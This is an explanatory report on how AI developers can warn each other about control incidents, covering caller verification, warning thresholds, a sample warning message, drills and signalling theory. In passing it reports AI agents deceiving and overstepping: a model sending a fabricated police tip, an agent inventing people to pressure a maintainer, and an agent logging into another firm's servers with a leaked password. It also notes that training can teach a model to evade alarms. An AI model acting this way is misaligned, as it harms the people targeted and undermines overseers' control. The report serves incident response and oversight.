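AI can fake a familiar voice, which duty officers who have met will be tempted to trust. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. Video is not much safer. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call on which the colleagues he saw were fake.

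The impostor may be an AI rather than a person. According to TechRadar, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that this went undetected for 72 days. In the British government's tests described earlier, an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer. An agent that had got loose at one developer could send another developer a convincing message that everything was under control.

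Checking a caller's identity takes four steps, two of which require a meeting beforehand:

1. The companies exchange keys in person. Each gives the other a public key, which is a long number that can check signatures made with a matching private key. The duty officers keep the private keys on small hardware devices. They also read out each key's fingerprint, a short code computed from it, to make sure that nobody has substituted a different key.
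2. The sender signs her message, including the time and a serial number. The receiver checks the signature against the key on file. She rejects a serial number she has seen before, because an intruder could have recorded a genuine warning and sent it again.
3. The receiver hangs up and calls the number on her printed card, ignoring any number in the message. The number on her screen proves little, since callers can fake it.
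4. Each officer challenges the other with the next word on a paper list that they exchanged at the meeting, and the other replies with the word paired with it. Both then cross out the pair. A permanent password would be worthless once an eavesdropper had heard it.

Someone who stole the key would fail at the third step unless they could also answer the company's phone. Someone who had diverted the phone number would still need the key, and an intruder with both would still need the paper list. These checks cannot stop a dishonest duty officer, which is one reason to have the deputy confirm any request that would do serious harm if it were false.

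Sometimes a genuine caller will fail the checks, perhaps because she left the list at home. The receiver can still search her own logs for what the caller describes, since that does no harm. But the receiver should not tell the caller anything or shut anything down until someone passes the checks.

### When to call

Developers deciding what is serious enough to use the line could start with the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. The agencies define a control incident as one involving "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit. They treat an agent's actions as instructed if, for example, it obeys hidden commands that an attacker planted on a web page. They also define a near miss, which stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

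The definition fills a gap, because an AI system is the source of a control incident rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that both Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the older definitions didn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The new definition also covers harm without hacking, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment or operating machinery.

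The definition works well as a rule for waking a company's own duty officer. It is too broad as a rule for calling another company, because many control incidents are contained within one company and nobody else needs to hear about them that night. It is also too narrow. A company whose servers are under attack needs the same warning whether the agent acted alone or followed an attacker's hidden commands, and in the first hour the caller usually can't tell which. The definition also leaves out stolen weights and flaws in shared software. The duty officer therefore needs to ask whether another organisation could use the news within the next day to prevent or limit harm.

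Severity scales don't yet settle when a developer should use the line. NIST, NSA and CISA leave incident scores to future work. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrections don't work. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, later rated the summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, at Level 2. The scale is meant to track how far the risk has developed, and a company that waited for Level 4 before using the line would not have used it in July.

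The caller also has to decide how sure to be. Suppose that a false warning costs the receiving company 40 staff hours, and that a true one that arrives in time saves it 2,000. (Both figures are invented.) If *p* is the probability that the warning is true, the call is worth making when

*p* × 2,000 > (1 − *p*) × 40,

which means when *p* is greater than 40/2,040, or about 2%. A company that always called at exactly 2% would send 49 false warnings for every true one. They would waste 1,960 hours, and the true one would save 2,000.

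The calculation leaves out alarm fatigue. Few duty officers would keep answering a phone if 49 out of 50 warnings were false. If the receiver becomes so tired of false warnings that she acts in time on only one true warning in ten, the average saving from a true warning drops to 200 hours and the threshold rises to 17%. No single call seems to cause this because each false warning affects how she responds to later calls.

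Liability raises the threshold as well. If each false warning also takes 160 hours of the sender's management and lawyers' time, the threshold becomes 200/2,200, or 9%. That still assumes the sender values the receiver's time as much as its own. A purely selfish company would rarely warn a competitor, since it would spend time on the call and the competitor would save the 2,000 hours. Companies therefore have good reason to promise in advance to call, as well as not to sue each other over honest mistakes.

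The caller could also spend an hour checking first. Suppose the check would show for certain whether the warning was true, but the delay would cut the saving to 1,500 hours. If the warning has a 5% chance of being true, calling immediately gains 62 hours on average and checking first gains 75. At 10%, calling immediately gains 164 hours and checking first gains 150, so calling immediately is better. The two options gain the same amount at about 7%.

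A question such as "Does this hostname belong to you?" takes less work to handle than a warning. The receiver might need an hour to answer it, so it can be worth asking even when an alarm would be premature. The line should have separate labels for questions and warnings, and the receiver should have to answer both. Hugging Face and OpenAI could have used the question label on 17 July.

Staff hours also leave out harm to people outside both companies, such as the fifteen whose computers ran a malicious package during Anthropic's tests. Counting it would lower the threshold, perhaps to almost nothing for a hazard that could kill people. In any case, nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance at three in the morning. Companies should do the arithmetic in advance and turn it into a short list of events that require a call:

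- One of the company's agents has used another organisation's credentials or entered its systems.
- Evidence from a break-in includes another developer's hostname, account or key.
- Intruders who stole weights or secrets used a method that would probably work elsewhere.
- Testers have found a dangerous capability, and a competitor is about to release a model that may share it.

### A model first message

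The first message has to give the recipient enough information to act on, and it has to be quick enough to write that it can be sent before the investigation is finished. The companies, addresses and events in the example below are invented.

> WARNING 1, from Larkfield AI to Northgate Models, Sunday, 02:40 UTC. This is not an exercise. Between 01:52 and 02:20 UTC, an agent in one of our hacking tests logged in to build.northgate.example 14 times with the account ci-deploy-7 and listed the contents of two storage folders. We have network logs and a record of its commands. We infer that the agent found the password in a public code repository and that nobody told it to use your systems. We do not know whether it copied any files. We are 95% confident that the agent was ours, 80% that it acted without instructions, and 60% that no other agent of ours has used the account. We stopped the test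 at 02:26, paused 31 similar tests and saved the logs. We have not tried the password ourselves. Please disable ci-deploy-7 now, and look for network address 203.0.113.44, activity by that account, and any file whose name begins "lf-notes". Please search your logs since Friday for that address, and call us immediately if you find it after 02:26, because that would mean something is still running. You may give the technical details to anyone who needs them to stop the harm, without naming us. Please keep everything else within your response team for 30 days or until we publish. These limits do not affect any report that the law requires. We will send the next update at 03:40 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new.

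Separating what Larkfield saw from what it inferred matters most, because Northgate can still trust the list of logins if the inference about the public repository is wrong. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for the same separation in incident records, and argues that an agent's fluent explanation of its own conduct cannot replace tool and network logs. For the same reason, Larkfield saved the commands rather than just asking the agent what it had done. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October guidance recommends that humans verify key facts, with a cross-check by models from a different family. For a first message, it will have to be enough for one person to compare the times and addresses with the original logs.

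Each claim has its own confidence estimate. A single "high confidence" at the top would have hidden Larkfield's uncertainty about its other agents, which Northgate most needs to know about when deciding how widely to search.

Standard vocabulary would help the receiver's tools and staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* reports that in November CISA began using a new form that describes suspicious activity in the terms of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue lists logging in with somebody's real password as "Valid Accounts". The form also asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, but an agent that strayed outside a test doesn't fit well into any of these categories. A sender should use the catalogue's names for the methods and plain words for the cause.

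Security teams also have a standard set of labels for limits on reuse, the Traffic Light Protocol. The October guidance is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it. Labels save time, but Larkfield had to spell out its terms because they let Northgate share some details and not others.

Larkfield left out the name of the model, its launch date and the purpose of the test, because none of these would help Northgate protect its servers. It also didn't repeat the password, because repeating it would be dangerous if anyone intercepted the message.

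### Acknowledging, handing over and closing

Northgate's duty officer should acknowledge the warning within ten minutes of receiving it. She repeats the request in her own words, gives her name and says when she will call back. This confirms that a person has understood the message, which an automatic receipt can't do. Acknowledging the warning doesn't mean that Northgate agrees with Larkfield's account or accepts blame for leaving a password in public. If Northgate hasn't replied after ten minutes, Larkfield tries the backup route. After 20 minutes it calls the deputy, and after 30 the head of security.

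From then on, each company keeps a log of what it has learned, what it has promised and which requests are still open. It also saves copies of outside evidence because, as the SC Media commentary points out, a web page that influenced an agent may change or disappear before investigators read it. National Law Review says the guidance recommends that, once the immediate danger has passed, the developer give the victim's responders a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did. The guidance also covers third parties whose systems the agent passed through on the way to the victim, such as the Modal customer in July.

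When an incident outlasts a shift, the outgoing officer should go through the log with her replacement and introduce him to the other company in a joint call before she leaves. The call lets him pass the identity checks while she is still there to vouch for him. The companies should also avoid changing shifts at the same hour, because two new officers could easily each assume that the other side was dealing with an open request.

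Both companies should agree before closing an incident, because each can see only part of it. Larkfield may have stopped its agent while Northgate still has a hidden account that the agent created. They can reasonably close the incident once the affected company has cancelled the exposed credentials and searched for the indicators, three days have passed without new activity, and every other known victim has been told.

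The guidance's conditions for restarting the tests, as listed by National Law Review, include rebuilding from clean copies, confirming that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and documenting the decision to restart and the remaining risk that the company has accepted. A company can also replay the agent's recorded actions to see whether the new controls would catch them, but this checks only the route that the agent took last time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. For example, if an agent escapes in one run out of 20, a single new run has a 95% chance of looking clean even if the company has fixed nothing. The chance that every run looks clean falls below 5% only after 59 runs.

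Incidents during training need particular care because, according to the guidance, the recovery itself may reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect. For instance, a developer that trained its model to avoid triggering an alarm might end up with a model that still breaks the rules but no longer sets off the alarm.

### Drills

The simplest drill is an unannounced call on a weekend night. The companies should measure how long it takes to reach someone who can pause a run, since a switchboard that answers in five seconds may still take an hour to find that person. Once or twice a year, they should switch off the main route and repeat the test on the backup. They should also have a colleague whose voice the officer on duty knows, or a clone of that voice, call and give the wrong challenge word. An officer who lets the caller through because he sounds desperate can learn from the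 mistake when it does little harm.

Drill messages need a clear label, and real ones need to state that they are real, as Larkfield's did. Otherwise an officer who has been through many exercises may mistake a real message for another drill.

Full rehearsals work best with real material. O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes a Google exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which staff act out scenarios that can be based on the company's past incidents. Rehearsals can be short. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails in a high-stakes setting. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that drills cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

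Researchers have also rehearsed a more extreme situation, loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A control incident can be much smaller. They argue for comprehensive emergency protocols. Two exercises that IST ran in 2025 suggest that governments were far from having them.

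The first took place in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a technology conference at Johns Hopkins University. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had achieved artificial general intelligence. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They had to decide how far to trust incomplete information, how to contain the danger, and what response would be proportionate and legal.

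The participants struggled with all of this. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations, and doubted anyone could write one to cover them all. The organisers concluded that existing models of crisis response may not suit threats that develop this quickly and ambiguously. IST ran a second exercise in June, also about a time-sensitive loss of control at an AI laboratory.

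IST has drawn somewhat different lessons from the two exercises over time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the institute wanted to test its working group's suspicion that policymakers knew much less about loss of control than laboratories did, and that the exercises confirmed a "very real knowledge and perception gap". In August 2026, IST wrote that the exercises had shown that monitoring and response mechanisms lagged well behind what AI models could do. The first conclusion is easier to accept, because a role-play can show that participants lack a plan but doesn't test monitoring software. IST's accounts also give no response times and don't compare teams with and without a plan.

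Neither account describes a call between two developers. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans a group for people who manage AI incidents and may hold exercises through it, which could include rehearsing such a call. The events of July would make a good script. One team would get the alerts that OpenAI saw and another the logs that Hugging Face collected, and neither would know what the other had. The organisers would measure how long the teams took to compare hostnames, first with only a general security mailbox and then with a direct line.

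## How warnings are misread, distorted or disbelieved

A duty officer can pass every identity check, send her warning on time and get a prompt acknowledgement, and the other company may still do nothing. She may have been wrong about what her own systems were doing, or her lawyers may have removed the most important sentence. The receiver may have misread the message as something more familiar, or understood it but suspected a trick. These four failures need different remedies, but they look the same to outsiders, who see only that the warning had no effect.

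### From the sender's logs to the receiver's decision

In the invented warning from Larkfield AI to Northgate Models, an agent had logged in to Northgate's servers with a leaked password. Larkfield's engineers could easily have misread the logins, either by blaming their own agent when an intruder was using their machines or by dismissing the logins as a harmless part of the test. OpenAI's responders made the second kind of mistake on 27 June, when they saw agents cooperating and let the run continue. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July, when it asked Hugging Face only about OpenAI's own data. A sender can't remove errors it doesn't know about, which is one more reason to separate observations from inferences in the message.

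The wording of a warning can change before it is sent. Suppose Larkfield's engineer writes, "We do not know whether the agent copied any files." A lawyer who wants to concede as little as possible changes this to "We have no evidence that the agent copied any files." Both sentences are true, but the second suggests that somebody has checked, so Northgate may leave its own search until Monday. Without anyone deliberately lying, a manager may then tell his chief executive that "no files were copied," which nobody knows to be true.

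Editing weakens confidence estimates in the same way. One editor changes "80% confident" to "likely", the next changes that to "possible", and each thinks the change is prudent. If a company's lawyers add "may" to every notice, readers can no longer tell its serious notices from its trivial ones. Lawyers can reasonably remove a customer's name or a trade secret, but they should leave the technical indicators unchanged, as should governments relaying a warning. They should also leave statements of what is unknown unchanged, and the engineer should read the final version before it goes out.

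The officer on duty at Northgate may have handled forty leaked passwords that year and may treat this as another one. Hugging Face's investigators had much better evidence in July, but both explanations they suggested involved a human attacker. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how governments judge their adversaries, argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests affect which indicators people find credible. Her theory predicts that political leaders and intelligence agencies in the same country will find different indicators credible. Something similar could happen inside a company if the chief executive judges a warning by her last conversation with the rival's chief executive, while the security team judges it by whether the network address appears in its logs.

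An acknowledgement in the receiver's own words can expose a misreading. If Northgate's officer says "so one of our passwords has leaked", Larkfield's officer can tell that Northgate has missed the part about the agent.

It doesn't reduce suspicion, because a suspicious receiver understands the message but wonders why a competitor sent it. How much the motive matters depends on the request. Northgate hardly needs to care why Larkfield asks it to disable one account for an hour, since doing so causes little disruption, but it needs to care a great deal if Larkfield asks it to stop training its next model.

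### How much a warning should change the receiver's mind

Suppose that when developers investigate something odd, there is a real danger 5% of the time. If the danger is real, the developer sends a warning 80% of the time. If it isn't, the developer still sends one 4% of the time, by honest mistake. (All these figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 investigations, 50 concern a real danger and produce 40 warnings. The other 950 produce 38. Northgate therefore gets 78 warnings, of which 40 are true:

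P(danger | warning) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.040 / 0.078 ≈ 51%.

This probability is lower than most people would guess for a sender who stays quiet in 96% of harmless cases. Harmless cases are 19 times as common as dangerous ones, so even a low error rate produces many false warnings. The warning still raises the probability tenfold. Of the 922 investigations that produce no warning, ten involve a real danger, so silence lowers the probability from 5% to about 1%.

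Each of the four failures changes one of the numbers in the calculation.

| What changes | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| The sender misreads harmless events twice as often (8%) | 34% |
| Lawyers hold back half of the true warnings and none of the false ones | 34% |
| The receiver believes real dangers occur only 1% of the time | 17% |
| The receiver thinks a rival would lie in a tenth of the harmless cases that it recognises as harmless | 24% |
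| The receiver believes both of the last two | 6% |

Most of the warnings that lawyers hold back might well be true, because serious incidents carry more liability and get more legal attention. The last row is the most troubling because a receiver who thinks such dangers are rare and doesn't much trust the sender could hear an accurate warning, reason about it correctly, and conclude that it is almost certainly false.

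A second warning from another developer would raise the probability from 51% to about 95% if that developer had the same error rates and had reached its conclusion independently. If it was only passing on what Larkfield had told it, the probability should stay at 51%. If it and Larkfield used the same faulty monitoring tool, the second warning would add less than it seemed to. Northgate should therefore ask anyone who confirms a warning how they know.

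### Asking a rival to halt

Whether 51% is high enough depends on the request. Suppose Larkfield asks Northgate to halt a training run because of a danger that both companies' models may share. Northgate loses 10 units by halting, whether or not the danger is real, and 100 by ignoring a real danger. If *p* is the probability of danger, Northgate should halt when 100*p* is greater than 10, or when *p* is above 10%. 51% is well above that, so Northgate should act on the warning even though it is almost as likely to be false as true.

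Honest warnings would be valuable to Northgate even with their errors. Without warnings, it would never halt and would lose an average of 5 per investigation (5% of 100). If it halted at every honest warning, it would lose an average of 1.78, made up of 0.78 from halts and 1.00 from dangers that nobody warned it about.

Now suppose Larkfield gains 6 whenever Northgate halts, because it catches up on a competitor, and loses nothing by asking. If Northgate halts whenever Larkfield asks, Larkfield does best to ask every time, whether or not there is a danger. Northgate can work this out, so it learns nothing from the request, its estimate stays at 5% and it carries on training. When Larkfield one day has a real danger to report, Northgate can't tell the warning from a false one, because Larkfield would say the same thing if it were lying.

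Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this kind of problem in general. Their sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and sends a message, after which the receiver chooses an action that affects both of them. They proved that when the two want different things, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in one of the proofs and repaired it. The theorem survived.)

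Exact reports fail when the sender wants a stronger response than the receiver does. Suppose a danger's severity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Northgate wants its response to match the severity, while Larkfield always wants a response 10 points stronger. If Northgate believed exact numbers, Larkfield would report a danger of 50 as 60. Northgate would learn to subtract 10, Larkfield would start adding 20, and soon Northgate could no longer infer the severity from the reports.

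Larkfield can still send a credible warning with two words, even though it can't with exact numbers. It says "minor" below 30 and "serious" above it, and Northgate responds at the middle of each range, with 15 to "minor" and 65 to "serious". At a severity of exactly 30, Larkfield wants a response of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so either word suits it equally well. Below 30 it prefers the response to "minor" and above 30 the response to "serious", so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted a response only 5 points above the actual severity, three grades could be credible, and if it wanted 25 or more extra points, none could. Communication can therefore be more precise when the two developers' interests are closer. Competitors who share a detailed severity scale may learn less from it than the number of levels suggests, particularly at the alarming end, since "serious" covers 70 of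 the 100 points here.

The request to halt carries no information in this example, but that result depends on assumptions that real developers can sometimes avoid. One is that every sender would lie for a gain of 6. If some never would, Northgate can still take such requests seriously. With the error rates above, it should halt if it thinks fewer than about 35% of senders would lie when they know there is no danger. It doesn't need to trust its rivals very much, because ignoring a real danger is ten times as bad as halting.

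The companies may also deal with each other again. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites work by Anne Sartori showing that a state's need to keep its reputation can make its threats credible. If other companies had a 30% chance of discovering a lie by Larkfield, and it would then lose cooperation worth 20, the expected penalty would be 6, which cancels the gain from lying. A company that expects to be far ahead of everyone within a year may care less about its reputation than one that expects to need the others' help.

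A third assumption is that a liar can send any message that an honest sender can. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) contrast this assumption with communication using "hard" information, where the available messages depend on the facts. A working password is hard information, because Larkfield can't supply one that it doesn't have. A log file falls between the two, since a company could forge one if it put in enough effort and accepted the legal risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers such intermediate cases, where lying is possible but difficult or risky.

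The slides also note that the receiver in a cheap-talk model cannot commit in advance to a rule for responding, but Northgate might be able to. Suppose it promises to halt for a tenth of the requested time whenever Larkfield asks, and can find out within that time whether the danger is real. Northgate loses 1 from each short halt and another 9 from continuing it when the danger is real. Even if Larkfield asked every time, Northgate would lose 1.45 on average, compared with 5 if it ignored every request. This result depends on Northgate being able to check the claim that quickly.

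### Halting first

Northgate could also watch what Larkfield does. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices, using "signal" more narrowly than is usual in signalling theory. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a review of his work, describes his signals as expressions of intention that an actor can make "on the cheap". Indices are behaviour that an actor can't easily fake, because it demands too great a sacrifice or is too much a part of what the actor is. Larkfield's emailed statement that it takes the danger seriously is a signal in Jervis's sense. A sharp fall in its data centre's electricity use is closer to an index, although maintenance would also cause one, and Larkfield could stage one if it knew that Northgate was watching.

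*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides costly signals into two types. A government sinks costs when it spends money it cannot recover, for example on mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down in public. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Real actions often do both, as Slantchev argues about military moves. The same applies to a developer that takes its main product offline, since it loses revenue immediately and would look foolish if it resumed a day later without explanation.

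Suppose Northgate will halt only if Larkfield halts first, and Larkfield also loses 10 by halting. If Larkfield is lying, it loses 10 to gain 6, so it ends up 4 worse off. If Larkfield is honest and faces the same danger, it has reason to halt anyway, because it loses 10 but avoids a loss of 100. Northgate can therefore rule out the lie if it sees Larkfield halt.

Larkfield's halt can't rule out a mistake, because Larkfield would halt just as sincerely if it had misread its logs. If suspicion had lowered Northgate's estimate from 51% to 24%, the halt would raise it back to 51% but no higher.

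The result also holds only if a liar would lose more than 6 by halting. A company that was about to close for maintenance, or had run short of chips, might lose only 4 by halting and so gain 2 from the lie. A developer that trails its rivals might also lose little, because few people would miss its systems. Northgate should estimate how much this sender loses by this particular halt, though this may be hard to do from outside.

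Sending the request to more companies can make lying profitable again. If two rivals would each halt, and each halt is worth 6 to Larkfield, a lie gains it 12, more than the 10 it loses by its own halt. To be credible, a company must therefore give up more when it asks a whole industry group to halt than when it asks one company. This is a problem because a company ought to warn the whole group about a real danger that many developers share.

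Timing can also undo the result. Suppose Larkfield's cost of 10 and its gain of 6 both build up evenly over ten days. If it quietly resumes after five days while Northgate stays idle for all ten, it will have incurred a cost of 5 and gained 6. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) calls costs that a sender incurs over time "installment costs" and notes that the sender may stop incurring them. Northgate should plan to restart when Larkfield does, and it needs a way to notice. If it can't see whether Larkfield has halted at all, the announcement is only more cheap talk.

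Some honest senders will also refuse to halt. If the danger affects only Northgate's model, Larkfield would have to spend 10 to save its competitor 100. A self-interested company won't do that, though it may still send a free warning. Northgate would be wrong to treat Larkfield's refusal to halt as proof of a lie, but it might reasonably ask why Larkfield thinks its own model is safe.

People may not respond to costs as these models assume. Quek asked 1,707 American adults in 2017 to judge a fictional country's threat to go to war over a piece of territory. The threat cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. When the cost was sunk, paid in instalments or due only if the country backed down, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than no cost did, but a cost of 2 did not. When the country had already paid the cost but would get it back by carrying out the threat, even a cost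 of 2 made the threat more believable.

A developer could use that exception by arranging backup suppliers for its customers before it asks anyone else to halt. This costs money, but it makes a long halt cheaper, so a promise to stay offline for a month becomes easier to believe. The other results suggest that pausing a minor side project would not convince anyone. The participants were online volunteers reading about imaginary countries, and security engineers may respond differently. But Quek also cites his own earlier experiment, in which senders with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal and receivers were no more likely to give way when they did. Northgate might therefore carry on even after watching Larkfield halt at great expense.

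### Why endless acknowledgements don't help

Some actions work only if both companies take them at the same time. Suppose Larkfield finds an intruder who has broken into both networks. If the companies lock him out together, each gains 6. If only one does, he learns he has been detected and comes back through the other company's network, and the company that acted alone loses 10. Larkfield sends a message proposing that they both act at noon, but 1% of messages go missing.

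Northgate replies that it agrees, but it can't be sure its reply has arrived, so Larkfield confirms the reply, Northgate confirms the confirmation, and so on. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) studied a game of this kind, in which two computers exchange messages automatically until one gets lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent. Rubinstein showed that perfectly rational players will never act together, however many messages get through.

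The argument starts with silence. If Northgate has received nothing, it has no reason to act. Now suppose Larkfield has sent its message and heard nothing back. Either the message got lost, which happens 1% of the time, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which happens 0.99% of the time. The first is slightly more likely (50.25% to 49.75%), and in that case Northgate won't act. If Larkfield acts, its expected result is at best

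0.4975 × 6 − 0.5025 × 10 ≈ −2,

so it stays put. Northgate can follow this reasoning. If it has replied and heard nothing more, its reply has probably gone missing, which would mean that Larkfield is staying put, so Northgate does too. The same reasoning applies to the third message and to every later one. With a 1% loss rate the computers exchange about 100 messages on average, and the players then do exactly what they would have done if neither had sent any.

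The two sides lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each message adds only one more layer, so no finite number of messages is enough. Rubinstein called his own example paradoxical, and it is hard to imagine two engineers with fifty confirmations on their screens still refusing to act.

The companies can avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand to stop after one acknowledgement. Northgate replies and acts at noon, and Larkfield acts at noon if it has received the reply. Because Northgate expects no further message, it learns nothing from not getting one. Its reply had a 99% chance of arriving, so acting is worth 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 10, or 5.84. Once Larkfield has the reply, it knows that Northgate will act. Under this rule both companies act 98% of the time, neither does 1% of the time, and Northgate acts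 alone slightly less than 1% of the time.

That last risk never disappears, but Northgate can reduce it by sending its reply over two routes. If each route loses 1% of messages and the two fail independently, both copies will go missing only once in 10,000 times. A phone call also helps because each officer can hear the other agree.

When more than two developers need to coordinate, they should all join one call. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, found that coordination can still fail when three or more players meet publicly but never all together. Six companies that talk in overlapping pairs could each be unsure what the others have heard.

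Most warnings don't involve this problem. Northgate should disable an exposed account whether or not Larkfield knows it has done so, and officers who keep confirming each other's confirmations only delay the repair.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September, three competing services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, failed at roughly the same time. Nobody had sent a warning, so engineers and customers had to draw conclusions from the failures they could see. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, published during the outage at 8:36 a.m. Pacific time, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

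Downdetector, which tracks outages by counting user complaints, made the failures look even more closely linked than they were. According to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Google's Gemini and the coding tool Cursor rose within about half an hour. The complaints about Cursor were not independent evidence, because Cursor runs on other companies' models and blamed Grok and Claude for its trouble. Google never confirmed a general Gemini outage, only a partial problem with newly created access keys for its developer service.

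People soon guessed that a shared supplier had failed, which was sensible because a single fault would explain all the outages. Newsbeast's *Παγκόσμιο blackout στις πλατφόρμες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek news report, cited early expert assessments that pointed to large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and to shared internet connections. But ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally.

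The companies gave their own accounts over the following hours. The table combines the times and causes given by ITPro and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). All times are Pacific.

| Service | Trouble began | Company reported it fixed | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. or earlier | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
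| ChatGPT and Codex | About 7:43 a.m. | Fix at 8:17 a.m., closed at 9:15 a.m. | A routing error |

Claude and Grok may well have had the same problem. SpaceX, which runs the Memphis centre, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. But Anthropic also uses other companies' infrastructure, and it did not say which part had failed.

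ChatGPT's trouble started about 80 minutes after Claude's. Some users suggested that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits this theory, but a routing error could also have happened independently, and OpenAI did not say what caused it. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the failures were a coincidence or had an unseen shared cause.

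A rough calculation makes coincidence more plausible than it felt that morning. Suppose each service has a noticeable outage on one day in 20 (an invented figure). If the outages were independent, all three services would fail on the same day about once in 8,000 days, or every 22 years. But if Claude and Grok failed together because of a problem in Memphis, only ChatGPT's failure on the same day would be a coincidence. That would happen about once in 400 days, or every 13 months.

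For another developer, the more worrying possibility was that somebody had halted a model on purpose. For the first hour, a company that takes its best-selling product offline because of a serious danger looks exactly like one with a broken data centre. Two days earlier, Axios had reported that Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, so a nervous engineer could have read the outage as the next step and halted her own systems for no reason. She might also have concluded that outages mean nothing, and later ignored a rival's deliberate halt. A developer that halts because of a danger therefore has to tell the others why, and one that has only had a breakdown could say so in a sentence when they ask.

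## Checking what the other side says

A company can ask a rival what has happened and get an answer in minutes, but it still has to decide whether to believe it. How well it can check the answer depends on how much time it has. Within hours it can search its own records, within days it can compare logs with the other company, and within weeks outside investigators can examine the evidence.

### Within hours: searching one's own records

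Northgate, the receiver in the invented example, had reason to believe Larkfield's warning with a probability of about 51%. Suppose the warning describes a trace that turns up in the receiver's logs in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and in 5% of the others. (These figures are invented too.) Of the 78 warnings in the earlier calculation, 40 were true and 38 false. Searches would find a match for 36 of the true ones and about two of the false ones:

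P(danger | warning and match) = (40 × 0.90) / (40 × 0.90 + 38 × 0.05) = 36 / 37.9 ≈ 95%.

If Northgate finds nothing, the probability falls to 4/40.1, or about 10%. That was also the threshold above which Northgate should halt a training run, so halting and continuing would be almost equally good choices.

The calculation works only if whatever caused a false warning did not also cause the match. Suppose the two companies are testing a product together, and Larkfield's night shift mistakes the test's scheduled logins for a runaway agent. Northgate will find the logins where Larkfield said they would be, because the test produced both the warning and the match. If 60% of false warnings came with a match this way, finding a match would raise the probability only to 61%, and if 90% did, the probability would stay at 51%. A dishonest sender could also create a match by logging in with the leaked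 password and then reporting the login.

Northgate can guard against this by looking for something that Larkfield hasn't mentioned and that the harmless explanation wouldn't predict. Larkfield can help by holding back a detail, such as the name of a folder the agent opened, and asking Northgate what it finds. The match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's evidence in July was convincing partly because Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI mentioned them, so OpenAI's message could not have led it to suspect them. Even so, OpenAI treats the credentials only as evidence that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident, with the shared hostname and storage account as further support.

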